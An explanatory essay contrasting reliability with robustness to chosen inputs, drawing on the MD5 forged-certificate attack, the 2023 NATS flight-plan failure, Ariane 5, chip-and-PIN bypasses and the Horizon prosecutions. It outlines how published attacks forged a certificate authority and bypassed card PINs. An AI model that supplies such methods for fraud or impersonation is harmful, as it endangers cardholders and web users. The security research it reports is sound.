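# Why machines trusted to be correct fail on adversarial inputs

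## Reliability on expected inputs and robustness to chosen ones

People trust some automated systems as if they could not be wrong. A program may come with a mathematical proof of correctness, a banking system may have run smoothly for decades, a game-playing program may beat every human champion, and a court may presume that a computer works unless somebody shows otherwise. Each is a good reason for trust over a certain range of inputs, but a system can still fail outside that range. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses or builds to make a system fail. Inputs can also cause failures when nobody intends harm, as when a valid flight plan disrupted UK air traffic control in 2023. Cryptographers, software engineers and machine-learning researchers study such failures using a small set of shared terms.

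### The basic terms

A coin-operated vending machine can illustrate most of these terms. Its specification states what it must do, for which inputs and under which assumptions. For example, the owner might specify that the machine must credit each listed kind of coin at face value and return every other coin, as long as it has mains power. The machine is correct if it meets its specification on the inputs the specification covers. It could therefore credit a steel washer and still be correct, because the specification covers only coins and a washer is not a coin.

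The owner now amends the text so that the machine must return every other object. Reliability is the probability of a right result on inputs from ordinary use, here the coins that customers on that street carry. Robustness means giving right results on every input an opponent can supply, even one that no ordinary customer would carry, such as a disc that a forger has filed to the width and weight of a real coin.

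A claim that a machine is robust to every input an attacker can choose must state in writing what the attacker can do. This statement is called a threat model, and it lists what the attacker can see, send and change. For the vending machine, it might allow an attacker to push any object into the slot and watch the display, but not to open the cabinet. A claim of robustness under that threat model would not cover a thief who opens the cabinet with a crowbar.

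Suppose the owner fits a magnet that catches steel discs. The forger hears about the magnet and switches to brass. This is an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs against a particular defence after learning what it is. If the owner tests the magnet only on steel discs from past attacks, it will catch them all, but the owner will learn almost nothing about how it will handle future discs. A second coin sensor of the same make would not help much either, because the brass disc would fool both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a system and its backup fail on the same input from the same cause.

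Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a machine, that a system meets its specification. Unlike testing a sample of cases, a proof covers every case the claim describes. For example, someone could add a thousand pairs of odd numbers and get an even sum each time, but other pairs would remain unchecked. Writing the two numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 proves that the sum is always even, because it equals 2(a + b + 1).

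People write long proofs of this kind in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks whether each step follows the rules of logic, without judging whether the step is useful. The most important property of such a checker is soundness, which means that it never accepts a false claim, though it may reject some true ones.

Every correctness proof depends on things it doesn't prove, such as the compiler that translates the program, the runtime that supports it and the hardware underneath. Together, these are called the trusted computing base. A proof that the vending machine's program is correct would still depend on the coin sensor reporting the true metal and weight. The verification boundary, which separates the proved parts from the rest, would run between the program and the sensor. The brass disc causes the failure at the sensor, which the proof doesn't cover.

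### Two formulas

We write f for the system, S for its specification, D for the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and A for the set of inputs an opponent can supply.

| Reliability | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Pr[ f(x) meets S ], with x drawn at random from D | f(x) meets S for every x in A |

The left-hand formula gives a number between 0 and 1 that depends heavily on common inputs and very little on rare ones. The right-hand formula is either true or false, and a single bad input in A makes it false.

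If a machine gives a wrong answer on one input in 10^12, and ordinary use draws all inputs equally often, its reliability is 0.999999999999. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance (10^6 × 10^-12 = 10^-6) of seeing a fault. An opponent who has found the bad input and can send it will see the machine fail on every attempt, even though the reliability figure is correct.

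If D draws only from inputs in A, robustness over A implies perfect reliability on D. But reliability on D, however high, does not imply robustness over A. The only inputs that cause failure may have probability zero under D because ordinary use never produces them. The machine is then perfectly reliable on D, but an opponent can still make it fail by choosing one of those inputs from A.

### How much a clean record can show

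The "rule of three" is a standard way for testers to put an upper estimate on the failure rate after a run without failures. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who has read 20 pages without finding a typo. The rule puts the upper estimate for the share of pages with a typo at 3/20, or 15%. After 200 clean pages the estimate drops to 1.5%, but it never reaches zero.

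The rule follows from the chance that n independent tests all pass, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact form given in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. For the 20 pages, the exact limit is 13.9%, slightly below the 15% that 3/n gives. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty.

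Medical researchers often use the rule, partly to correct optimism. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or no complications that an event absent from a series can still happen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, the number its investigators thought they could recruit in two years. Even if none of those patients had suffered a liver problem, the rule would have shown only that the risk was below 2.4 per 1,000.

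For the machine that errs once in 10^12, a million tests without an error bound the failure rate at three in a million. That bound is correct, but it is three million times the real rate. Lowering it to 10^-12 would require 3 × 10^12 tests without an error, or about 95 years of testing at a thousand tests a second. These bounds also assume that the tests come from the same distribution as real use, which is a large assumption before that use has started.

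Even the 95 years of testing would not show that a program is safe against an opponent, because the derivation starts from (1 − p)^n, which assumes that inputs are drawn at random. An opponent chooses them by reading the source code, working backwards from the output she wants, or running a search that moves towards failure. Once she has a bad input, the chance of failure on it is 1, whatever the value of p.

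### MD5 and the forged certificate

The hash function MD5 clearly shows the gap between reliability and robustness. A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a fingerprint. MD5's fingerprints are 128 bits long. There are more possible messages than fingerprints, so some different messages must share one. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and MD5's safety depended on nobody being able to find one.

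In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) conjectured that finding a collision would take on the order of 2^64 operations, but added that the algorithm was new and deserved further analysis. A blind search would require about that many operations. Among n random messages there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-128, so a match becomes likely only when n approaches 2^64. A tester who hashed 2^40 random messages, roughly a trillion, would have about 2^79 pairs to compare and a 2^-49 chance of finding a collision, or about one in 560 trillion, so MD5 was highly reliable on random inputs.

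In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented an MD5 collision, a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint. They exploited the structure of MD5 rather than searching blindly. MD5 reads a message in blocks of 512 bits, and each block updates an internal state of 128 bits. Their method builds a pair of blocks for each message. The first blocks make the two internal states differ, and the second blocks make them equal again, so the fingerprints stay equal if identical text follows. By 2009 a collision of this basic type took less than a second on a single PC core, according to *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues.

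At first, MD5 collisions could do only limited damage, because the colliding blocks looked like random junk and the two messages had to be identical everywhere else. By 2007 Marc Stevens had removed much of this limitation with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker chooses two different beginnings and then computes blocks that make the messages' fingerprints match.

Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used that method to attack the certificate system behind the padlock in a web browser. A certificate binds a website's name to a cryptographic key, and a company called a certification authority signs it. Browsers have a built-in list of authorities whose signatures they accept. The authority signs only the certificate's fingerprint, so two certificates with the same fingerprint can carry the same signature.

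The team looked for an authority that still used MD5. Of about 30,000 certificates they had collected from authorities trusted by the Firefox browser, about 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. The team planned to compose two certificates with the same fingerprint. One was an ordinary website certificate that RapidSSL would sign. The other had a field set to "CA = TRUE", which makes its holder a certification authority that can sign certificates for others. The team hid the colliding blocks in the ordinary certificate's public key, which looks random anyway, and in the other certificate's comment field, which browsers ignore.

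The team also had to predict the serial number and validity period, which RapidSSL filled in itself, because the collision depends on every bit that comes before it. Both were predictable because RapidSSL's automatic system issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the buyer's last click and numbered certificates in sequence. The team could buy a certificate on a Thursday night to read the counter, pick a number about a thousand higher for Sunday night, compute the collision in between, and then buy more certificates to bring the counter up to that number.

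The computation took about 18 hours on some 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, then three to ten hours on a high-end quad-core PC. It needed about 2^51 calls to MD5's inner function, thousands of times less work than blind search. Attempts on three weekends failed because the signature came a second late or another customer bought a certificate at the wrong moment, but the attempt on the fourth weekend worked. The team copied RapidSSL's signature from the ordinary certificate onto the rogue one, and could then have impersonated any secure website, including sites whose own certificates didn't use MD5. They had spent 657 dollars on certificates. They dated the rogue certificate to August 2004 so that a browser with a correct clock would reject it as expired.

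Nothing malfunctioned. RapidSSL signed a legitimate request, browsers checked the signature properly, and MD5 computed the values Rivest had specified. The function had not changed between 1992 and 2008, and it still behaved as well as ever on random messages. But the set A had grown, because people had learned how to construct inputs that had always existed.

Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates as soon as the work became public. Sotirov and colleagues also described a simpler defence, random serial numbers, which would prevent an attacker from preparing the collision in advance. They called it a band-aid because it blocks one route of attack but leaves the weak function in place. They urged caution even about SHA-1, a common replacement, because theoretical attacks had already shown it to be weaker than designed.

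### Four places where a guarantee can break

A guarantee links a specification, some assumptions and a working system, and it matters for the repair which of them gave way.

The specification may be wrong. For example, under the owner's original specification, the vending machine credits a washer. A formal proof would not have caught this fault, because it would only have shown that the machine meets that specification. People find such faults by comparing the specification with the world it is meant to describe.

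MD5 failed because an assumption was false. Rivest had openly stated it as a conjecture, and engineers built signatures on it. At least after 2004, one could also call the authorities' rule of signing an MD5 fingerprint a bad specification, and which description fits depends on what people wrote down. The distinction is still useful in practice, because when an assumption fails, nobody has to look for a bug in the code, and everything that relies on that assumption becomes suspect at once.

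The implementation may depart from the specification. For example, if a programmer writes "more than" where the specification has "at least", a vending machine will refuse customers who pay the exact price. This is what most people mean by a bug, and formal verification deals with it directly, but only inside the verification boundary.

A learned system may never have acquired the intended rule, because nobody writes that rule into it. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs are good on a large collection of examples, and many different rules can fit the same examples. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to ten will pass every test drawn from that table, so nobody can tell from the marks whether the child can multiply. The same difficulty arises with image classifiers that label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on slightly altered ones. Searching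 for a faulty line of code does not help, because the program may be running exactly as its engineers wrote it. The engineers need to find out which rule the training produced.

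## A valid flight plan that stopped UK air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, one valid flight plan for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris Orly stopped automatic flight-plan processing at the UK's main air traffic control provider. Nobody had written the plan to cause harm, but within 20 seconds of its arrival both the main system and the backup had shut down.

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, conducted its own investigation of the failure. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), also commissioned an independent panel, which published its findings in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS and the panel agree on what happened, but the panel thought NATS could have done more to prevent it.

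### How the software lost track of the route

Airlines that fly through controlled European airspace file their flight plans with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. They write each plan in an international format called ICAO4444, which describes the route using waypoints (named positions) and airways (named routes that join them). The plan can leave out waypoints along an airway by naming the airway and the point where the aircraft will leave it. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a European format called ADEXP, which keeps the airline's text and adds a much longer list of waypoints.

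The converted plan then goes to a NATS program called FPRSA-R. This program extracts the part of the route that lies in UK airspace and passes it on towards the controllers' screens. In a preliminary report a week after the failure, NATS (2023) described the order in which the program searched the plan:

1. It searched the long ADEXP list for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV. It then found the exit point, SITET, in the same list.
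2. It looked for both points in the airline's original text. A search forwards from the start found APSOV. A search backwards from the end did not find SITET, because the airline had only written that the aircraft would follow airway UN859 from GWC to LGL, and SITET lies between those two points.
3. The program could cope with a missing exit point by trying the next waypoint along the route. This was ETRAT, which was also missing from the airline's text.
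4. It tried the next one, DVL, which stands for Deauville in Normandy. The backward search found the letters DVL in the airline's text and accepted them. There, however, they stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would cross early in its flight.

The two places are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. NATS printed the plan in its final report, with estimated times of 05:38 UTC at Devil's Lake and 11:32 UTC at APSOV. The program therefore had the flight leaving UK airspace almost six hours before entering it.

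The fault was that the backward search did not stop at the entry point, APSOV. An aircraft cannot leave UK airspace before it enters, so the program should have ignored everything before APSOV in the airline's text. It would then have rejected DVL and moved on to LGL, which appears after APSOV.

Duplicate names are a familiar problem in aviation. The CAA panel cited an estimate that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, and international standards keep such pairs far apart. A pilot is therefore unlikely to confuse a waypoint in Normandy with one in North Dakota, but a program that compares only the letters can still mix them up.

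The failure required more than two waypoints with the same name. They also had to lie outside the UK on opposite sides of it, with the later one close to the exit point. The airline's text had to contain the earlier waypoint but not the later one or the exit point. The same flight had operated before without meeting all these conditions because its exact track varied from day to day.

### Fifteen million plans and a missing check

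FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without losing both its main system and its backup. By the rule of three, that record puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/15,000,000, or one in five million plans. At roughly 8,000 plans a day, a shutdown like this one every 600 days or so would still have been within that limit.

The record also covered more than one version of the program. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 version and gave it the plan that had caused the shutdown. The old version made the same faulty search, but a separate test caught the nonsensical result, so the program sent the plan to staff for manual handling and kept processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, had rewritten much of this code in 2021 to handle a change in how aircraft could use the airspace controlled from Prestwick. The rewrite left out the test, which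 NATS had not known about.

NATS argued that the figure of 15 million still stood, because no such plan had reached either version before. The figure is a fair basis for estimating how rare these plans are, but it overstates the track record of the version that failed, which had been running for only about two years.

Before NATS accepted the 2021 version, the program had handled over 400,000 test plans, including some with other kinds of duplicate waypoints. If one plan in 15 million is dangerous, a random sample of 400,000 has less than a 3% chance of containing one. More random testing would therefore have been a poor way to find the fault.

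NATS had written a guide explaining how the program should extract the UK part of a route. The guide covered the condition that mattered here, but the supplier missed it when writing the code. NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and the formal tests did not cover this combination.

NATS concluded that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict, and recommended only that it keep applying its existing design methods effectively. The CAA panel instead recommended a review of how NATS checks its software, because NATS had identified the need to handle duplicate waypoints and should have confirmed that the code did so. The panel's argument is stronger, because a tester could have taken the rule from the guide and built a flight plan that would break a program lacking it, without having to predict a flight over Devil's Lake.

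### Why the backup stopped too

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and stood in a separate room, but it ran the same software. When the main system shut down, the backup took over, received the same plan, made the same searches and shut down too. This was a common-mode failure, like that of the two coin sensors that accept the same brass disc.

An identical backup protects well against random breakdowns. Suppose each machine has a chance q of breaking down at random on a given day, independently of the other. The chance that both break down that day is q². If q is 1 in 10,000, adding the second machine reduces the chance of having no working machine from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

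Suppose an input the software mishandles arrives with probability r. Both machines fail whenever it arrives, so the chance of losing both becomes roughly q² + r. If r is 1 in a million, this is about 1.01 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from r. A third identical machine would reduce q² to q³ but leave r unchanged.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware faults and broken connections. To protect against software faults, NATS would need a backup with different software, much as mathematicians can run one proof through independently written checkers. NATS already uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It told the panel that the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second program. Neither company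 knew of any air traffic provider that had done so.

The 2018 version suggests that a second program can be useful even when it shares some of the first one's mistakes. It contained the same faulty search but did not fail on the plan, because its programmers had included one extra test. It could not have served as the backup in 2023 without modification, because NATS had changed the program to suit new airspace arrangements.

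### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 had the same weakness on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions explained why in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its position and motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other failed. Much of the software came from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

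During this routine, the software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. A 16-bit signed integer has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, the whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A 64-bit floating-point number can be much larger. For example, 40,000 fits in the 64-bit format but exceeds the 16-bit maximum. A computer that kept only the lowest 16 bits would read it as 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. The computer on Ariane 5 instead raised an error, and the software had no instructions for recovering from it.

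Engineers had examined seven conversions of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit processor load, and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, and the value went over the limit.

The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

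FPRSA-R departed from its own design guide, while the Ariane software relied on an assumption that had stopped being true. But in both cases a duplicate ran the same code on nearly the same data, so it failed too. The board criticised a design culture in which engineers prepared only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down a faulty unit and switching to its duplicate makes sense.

### Six hours to remove one message

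At NATS, finding the bad plan took far longer than removing it. FPRSA-R received its plans from a message switch called AMS-UK, which kept each message in a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that the message had been dealt with. FPRSA-R shut down before it could confirm this plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Every time engineers reconnected the two systems, AMS-UK sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again.

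Staff had created a separate queue to hold new messages, and they believed that AMS-UK was no longer sending anything. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complicated faults in FPRSA-R. The first log entry did not identify the bad plan.

The failure happened at 08:32. On-site engineers tried to restart the software at 08:59, and an on-call specialist began helping from home soon afterwards. He arrived at 11:47 to restart the hardware, but that did not help either. NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. By 12:58 its engineers, who knew how the two systems interacted, had told staff how to isolate the message, though they did not yet know what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, five hours and 55 minutes after it had stopped.

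In the meantime, staff typed in flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a normal busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of earlier data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed routes and times. NATS therefore restricted departures to and through UK airspace from 11:00 and lifted the last restriction at 18:03.

According to NATS, 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace that day, compared with a forecast of 7,536. The difference includes both cancellations and flights that avoided UK airspace. Another 575 flights left late, by an average of about an hour and 50 minutes. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours affected 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000 more. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS expected a penalty of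 about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets that year.

### Whether to stop everything

Stopping is a reasonable response to flight data that look inconsistent, because controllers use these data to keep aircraft apart and a missing route is easier to notice than a wrong one. NATS told the panel that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were, so skipping one and continuing was risky. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing a message could corrupt the updates that followed. A complete stop also sets off an alarm immediately. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

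Stopping is safe only when the rest of the system can manage without the part that stopped. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground and work more slowly, but a rocket in flight can't wait for its navigation to come back. The Ariane board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead of shutting down.

The CAA panel accepted that safety came first, but thought the design should have included a better way to handle the plan, such as quarantining it. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already shut down the main system. NATS had told the panel that the program could not pass the plan to staff, because the error interrupted the checks needed to remove it from the queue. The 2018 version greatly weakens this argument, since it did pass the plan to staff and kept processing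 the rest, so the limitation came from how the newer code was written.

NATS estimated that manual editing at 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and expected it to produce more typing errors. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified, but recommended reviewing the backup arrangements, where NATS uses different software, and whether specialist engineers should be on site at busy times.

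### What changed afterwards

NATS first added filters to catch similar plans before they reached FPRSA-R. NATS (2023) announced on 6 September 2023 that it had implemented a solution to prevent any recurrence. A permanent software change on 19 September stopped the search from going back past the entry point. NATS also wrote instructions for recovering from the same fault, began reviewing when staff should call a supplier, and replaced the conference-call system that had frustrated airlines during the failure.

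The software change fixes the search that failed, but a different unforeseen flight plan could still stop FPRSA-R. In a July 2024 addendum, the panel reported that the CAA intended to work with NATS so that the program could keep running after errors outside its specification. The panel welcomed this and asked for a fix general enough to cover such errors.

The full review came out in November 2024 with 34 recommendations for NATS, the CAA, airlines, airports and the government. At that point NATS planned to replace FPRSA-R in 2030, after missing earlier targets in the 2000s and 2015. On that timetable, the repaired program remains in service in 2026. The panel warned that by 2030 the staff who know the old system well enough to maintain it will have retired.

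## Chip-and-PIN cards and the legal presumption that the computer is right

The flight plan that stopped UK air traffic control arrived by chance, but thieves deliberately look for failures in payment card systems because they can make money from them. The bank that investigates a disputed payment also owns nearly all the records.

British banks replaced signatures with chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2006. The chip is hard to copy, and a thief who steals the card should not know the PIN, the four-digit number that the customer types at the till. So when a customer denied making a payment that the records showed as "PIN verified", banks argued that the customer had been careless with the PIN or was lying.

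The UK's 2009 payment regulations required banks to refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under them, a record of the card's use was not necessarily enough to prove either, but banks often relied on the record anyway and refused the refund. Customers could at least ask a handwriting expert to examine a forged signature, whereas a PIN entry leaves no comparable evidence of who made it.

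### How a thief could pay without the PIN

The cards follow a standard called EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. A payment in a shop has three stages:

1. Card authentication. The terminal reads the card's details and checks a digital signature that shows which bank issued the card.
2. Cardholder verification. The terminal picks a method that the card supports, such as a PIN or a handwritten signature. For a PIN, it usually passes the digits to the card, which compares them with the number stored in its chip and answers yes or no.
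3. Authorisation. The card computes a short code from the amount, the date and other details, using a secret key that it shares only with the bank. The terminal forwards the code to the bank, which checks it and approves or declines the payment.

The code in the third stage protects the payment details from tampering, but nothing protected the card's confirmation of the PIN in the second stage, so the terminal could not verify that the confirmation came from the card.

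In *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues at the University of Cambridge exploited this by putting an electronic device between the card and the terminal. The device relayed the first- and third-stage messages unchanged. In the second stage, it blocked the PIN from reaching the card and sent the terminal a message that the PIN was correct, whatever digits the thief had typed. Because the card had received no PIN, it continued as it would for a signature transaction, which the standard allows. It then computed a genuine code, which the bank accepted.

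| | What it had on record | Why the payment went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Card | No PIN check requested | The standard permits payment by signature |
| Terminal | PIN accepted | It had received a "yes" in the right format |
| Bank | Genuine code, no failed verification | Nothing in the record required it to decline |

The bank received reports from both the terminal and the card, but it could not easily see the conflict between the two devices. The terminal's report had flags for failed checks, which stayed blank after either a successful PIN check or a successful signature. The card's report did show whether the card had checked a PIN, but each bank chose its own format for that report, and terminals generally could not read it. No part of the system compared the terminal's record that the PIN was accepted with the card's record that no PIN check was requested.

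Each part had followed its rules, so testing the card, the terminal or the bank's computer on its own would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the specification, which did not require the two records to match. Murdoch and colleagues pointed out that the relevant rules were spread across the EMV documents, the card networks' manuals and the banks' private formats. An engineer could know one of these thoroughly and still miss the problem.

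The team tried the attack on cards from six UK issuers, using ordinary shop terminals connected to the banks. The payments went through with a wrong PIN, and the receipts recorded the PIN as verified. The attack needed a genuine card that the owner had not yet cancelled, and it did not work at cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself. The tests showed that a thief who did not know the PIN could produce the record that banks were using against their customers, though they could not show that any particular customer was telling the truth.

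### From a rucksack to a forged card

The UK Cards Association, the trade body for card issuers, replied that the method was too complicated to threaten customers. It argued that a thief with a stolen card had easier ways to steal, and that there was no sign that criminals could carry out the attack. The Cambridge equipment did look impractical, with a laptop and a circuit board in a rucksack and wires running down a sleeve to a fake card, but Murdoch and colleagues expected criminals to be able to shrink it.

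Criminals were using forged chip cards by 2011. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined one for a French court and described it in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (2015). The criminals had cut the chip out of a stolen card, joined it to a second, programmable chip, and fitted both into the plastic body of another stolen card. The second chip handled the messages between the stolen chip and the terminal. A shopkeeper would have seen only a card slightly thicker than usual around the chip.

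Because the card was evidence, the investigators first had to study it without damaging it. X-rays showed the two chips and the wiring between them. They then measured the card's power use during a payment and found that the stolen chip did nothing while the terminal checked the PIN, which meant that only the second chip responded, as the Cambridge device had done.

Police traced the gang by comparing the times and places of the payments with mobile-phone records. They first arrested a woman who had been buying cigarettes and scratch cards for resale, then four others, including the engineer who had built the forged cards. Ferradi and colleagues put the loss at just under €600,000, from about 7,000 payments with 40 forged cards.

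The industry was right that most thieves used simpler methods, and €600,000 is a small sum in card fraud. But the trade body had judged the effort for a thief with one stolen card, whereas the gang's engineer had to solve the problem only once and could then build 40 cards. The small total is also no help to a customer who has lost €86 and cannot get it back because the bank considers the payment impossible.

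The French investigators described improvements to card authentication and extra checks in the payment network that stopped these forgeries, but kept some other measures secret. The bank can repair the original flaw by comparing the card's record of the PIN check with the terminal's. This works only if both records reach the bank in a form that it can read and a thief cannot change.

### The same weakness in contactless payments

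Contactless cards brought new messages and new ways to verify the customer. In *The EMV Standard: Break, Fix, Verify*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021) built a formal model of the standard, whose documents run to more than 2,000 pages. They analysed the model with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. They checked whether the bank would honour every payment the terminal accepted, and whether the terminal and the bank would each have the same payment details as the card.

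The search led to two attacks. The first let a thief use a stolen Visa card for a contactless payment large enough to need a PIN. The card sends the terminal a message about which checks are still needed, and nothing protected that message from changes. Altering it could make the terminal act as if the customer had already unlocked a phone with a fingerprint or a code. The team confirmed this on real terminals using two Android phones.

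The second attack cheats the merchant. When a terminal accepts a payment without contacting the bank, it sometimes cannot check the card's code. A thief can then supply a bad code and leave with the goods before the bank rejects the payment. For ethical reasons, the team did not try this in real shops.

Basin and colleagues proposed changes to the terminals that would work with existing cards, and proved in their model that the changed protocol met the properties they had tested. The proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the old attack, but it covers only what the model includes. A shop also benefits only after its terminals are updated.

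In a second paper in 2021, the same team bypassed the PIN on Mastercard cards by making the terminal treat them as Visa cards. Mastercard added checks to its network, and the researchers confirmed that their attack no longer worked. In 2023, Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo published another PIN bypass for Mastercard in *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*. They made card authentication fail in a way that the terminal tolerated, which removed the protection from a later message. Mastercard's earlier checks did not cover this adaptive attack.

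*Practical EMV Relay Protection* (Radu, Chothia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that took £1,000 from a locked iPhone by making a shop terminal look like a ticket gate. Visa gave an answer much like the one from 2010, saying that such schemes had proved impractical at scale outside the laboratory. Criminals have since started relaying, in which two phones pass messages between a card and a distant terminal. In April 2025 the Italian security firm Cleafy described SuperCard X, a malicious Android app sold to fraudsters. A caller pretending to work for the victim's bank persuades the victim to install the app and hold a card against the phone. An accomplice elsewhere then pays with a second phone. The terminal receives a genuine code from a genuine card, though the card's owner may be many miles from the shop.

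### From section 69 to the presumption

In a payment dispute, a court may have to decide how far to trust the bank's computer. England and Wales have a general rule, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. If there is evidence that the software may have gone wrong, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was working.

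The earlier rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, was stricter. A party could use a computer-produced document as evidence only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents.

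In 1995 the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to complain about this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the division head called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order. The Post Office expected to need computerised accounts when it prosecuted subpostmasters, who run its local branches.

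The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. The Commission had seen the main danger. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on Bentham's Gaze that criticises the presumption, recounts that the Commission asked how a defendant could produce evidence of a fault "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". But the Commission trusted the courts to accept very little evidence from a defendant who could not be expected to have more. Steven Murdoch, who had worked on the PIN attack, co-wrote the note.

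### Horizon

The Post Office began to introduce Horizon, its new branch accounting system, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. The *Law Gazette* counts more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 that relied on the system.

Horizon could produce a false shortfall without being attacked. In 2015, a worker from the Dalmellington branch in Scotland took £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach site and recorded its arrival. The screen did not move on, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the receipt four times. The accounts then showed that the site had received £32,000, which produced a shortfall of £24,000.

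Mr Justice Fraser examined this fault and many others in a civil case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 he found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Appeal courts began to overturn convictions, and in May 2024 the government introduced legislation to quash about 900 of them more or less at once, Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

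The defendants could not have found these faults themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew of errors a subpostmaster would not notice, and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. A defendant who suspected the computer had little evidence beyond the shortfall itself, which the prosecution treated as proof of theft.

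High reliability would not have shown that the accounts used in a prosecution were correct either, because those accounts are not a random sample. Suppose that 10,000 branches submit accounts in a given month, that 10 subpostmasters have stolen money, and that software errors create false shortfalls in 10 other branches. The software is right for 99.9% of branches. But a prosecutor who looks only at branches with shortfalls will find 20, and half of those subpostmasters will be innocent.

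### Cost and fairness

A presumption spares courts from hearing evidence on matters that nobody seriously disputes. Prosecutors use computer records in fraud, rape and driving cases, and many of these records come from phones or other devices that plainly worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warns that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked correctly. If Parliament restored section 69 unchanged, lawyers might have to apply it to text messages and emails as well as accounting software.

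The ministry also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but it does not answer the objection. If the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon was reliable, its lawyers would have had to look for records of errors or explain why they had not. Under the presumption, a defendant first had to find grounds to doubt a system she could not inspect.

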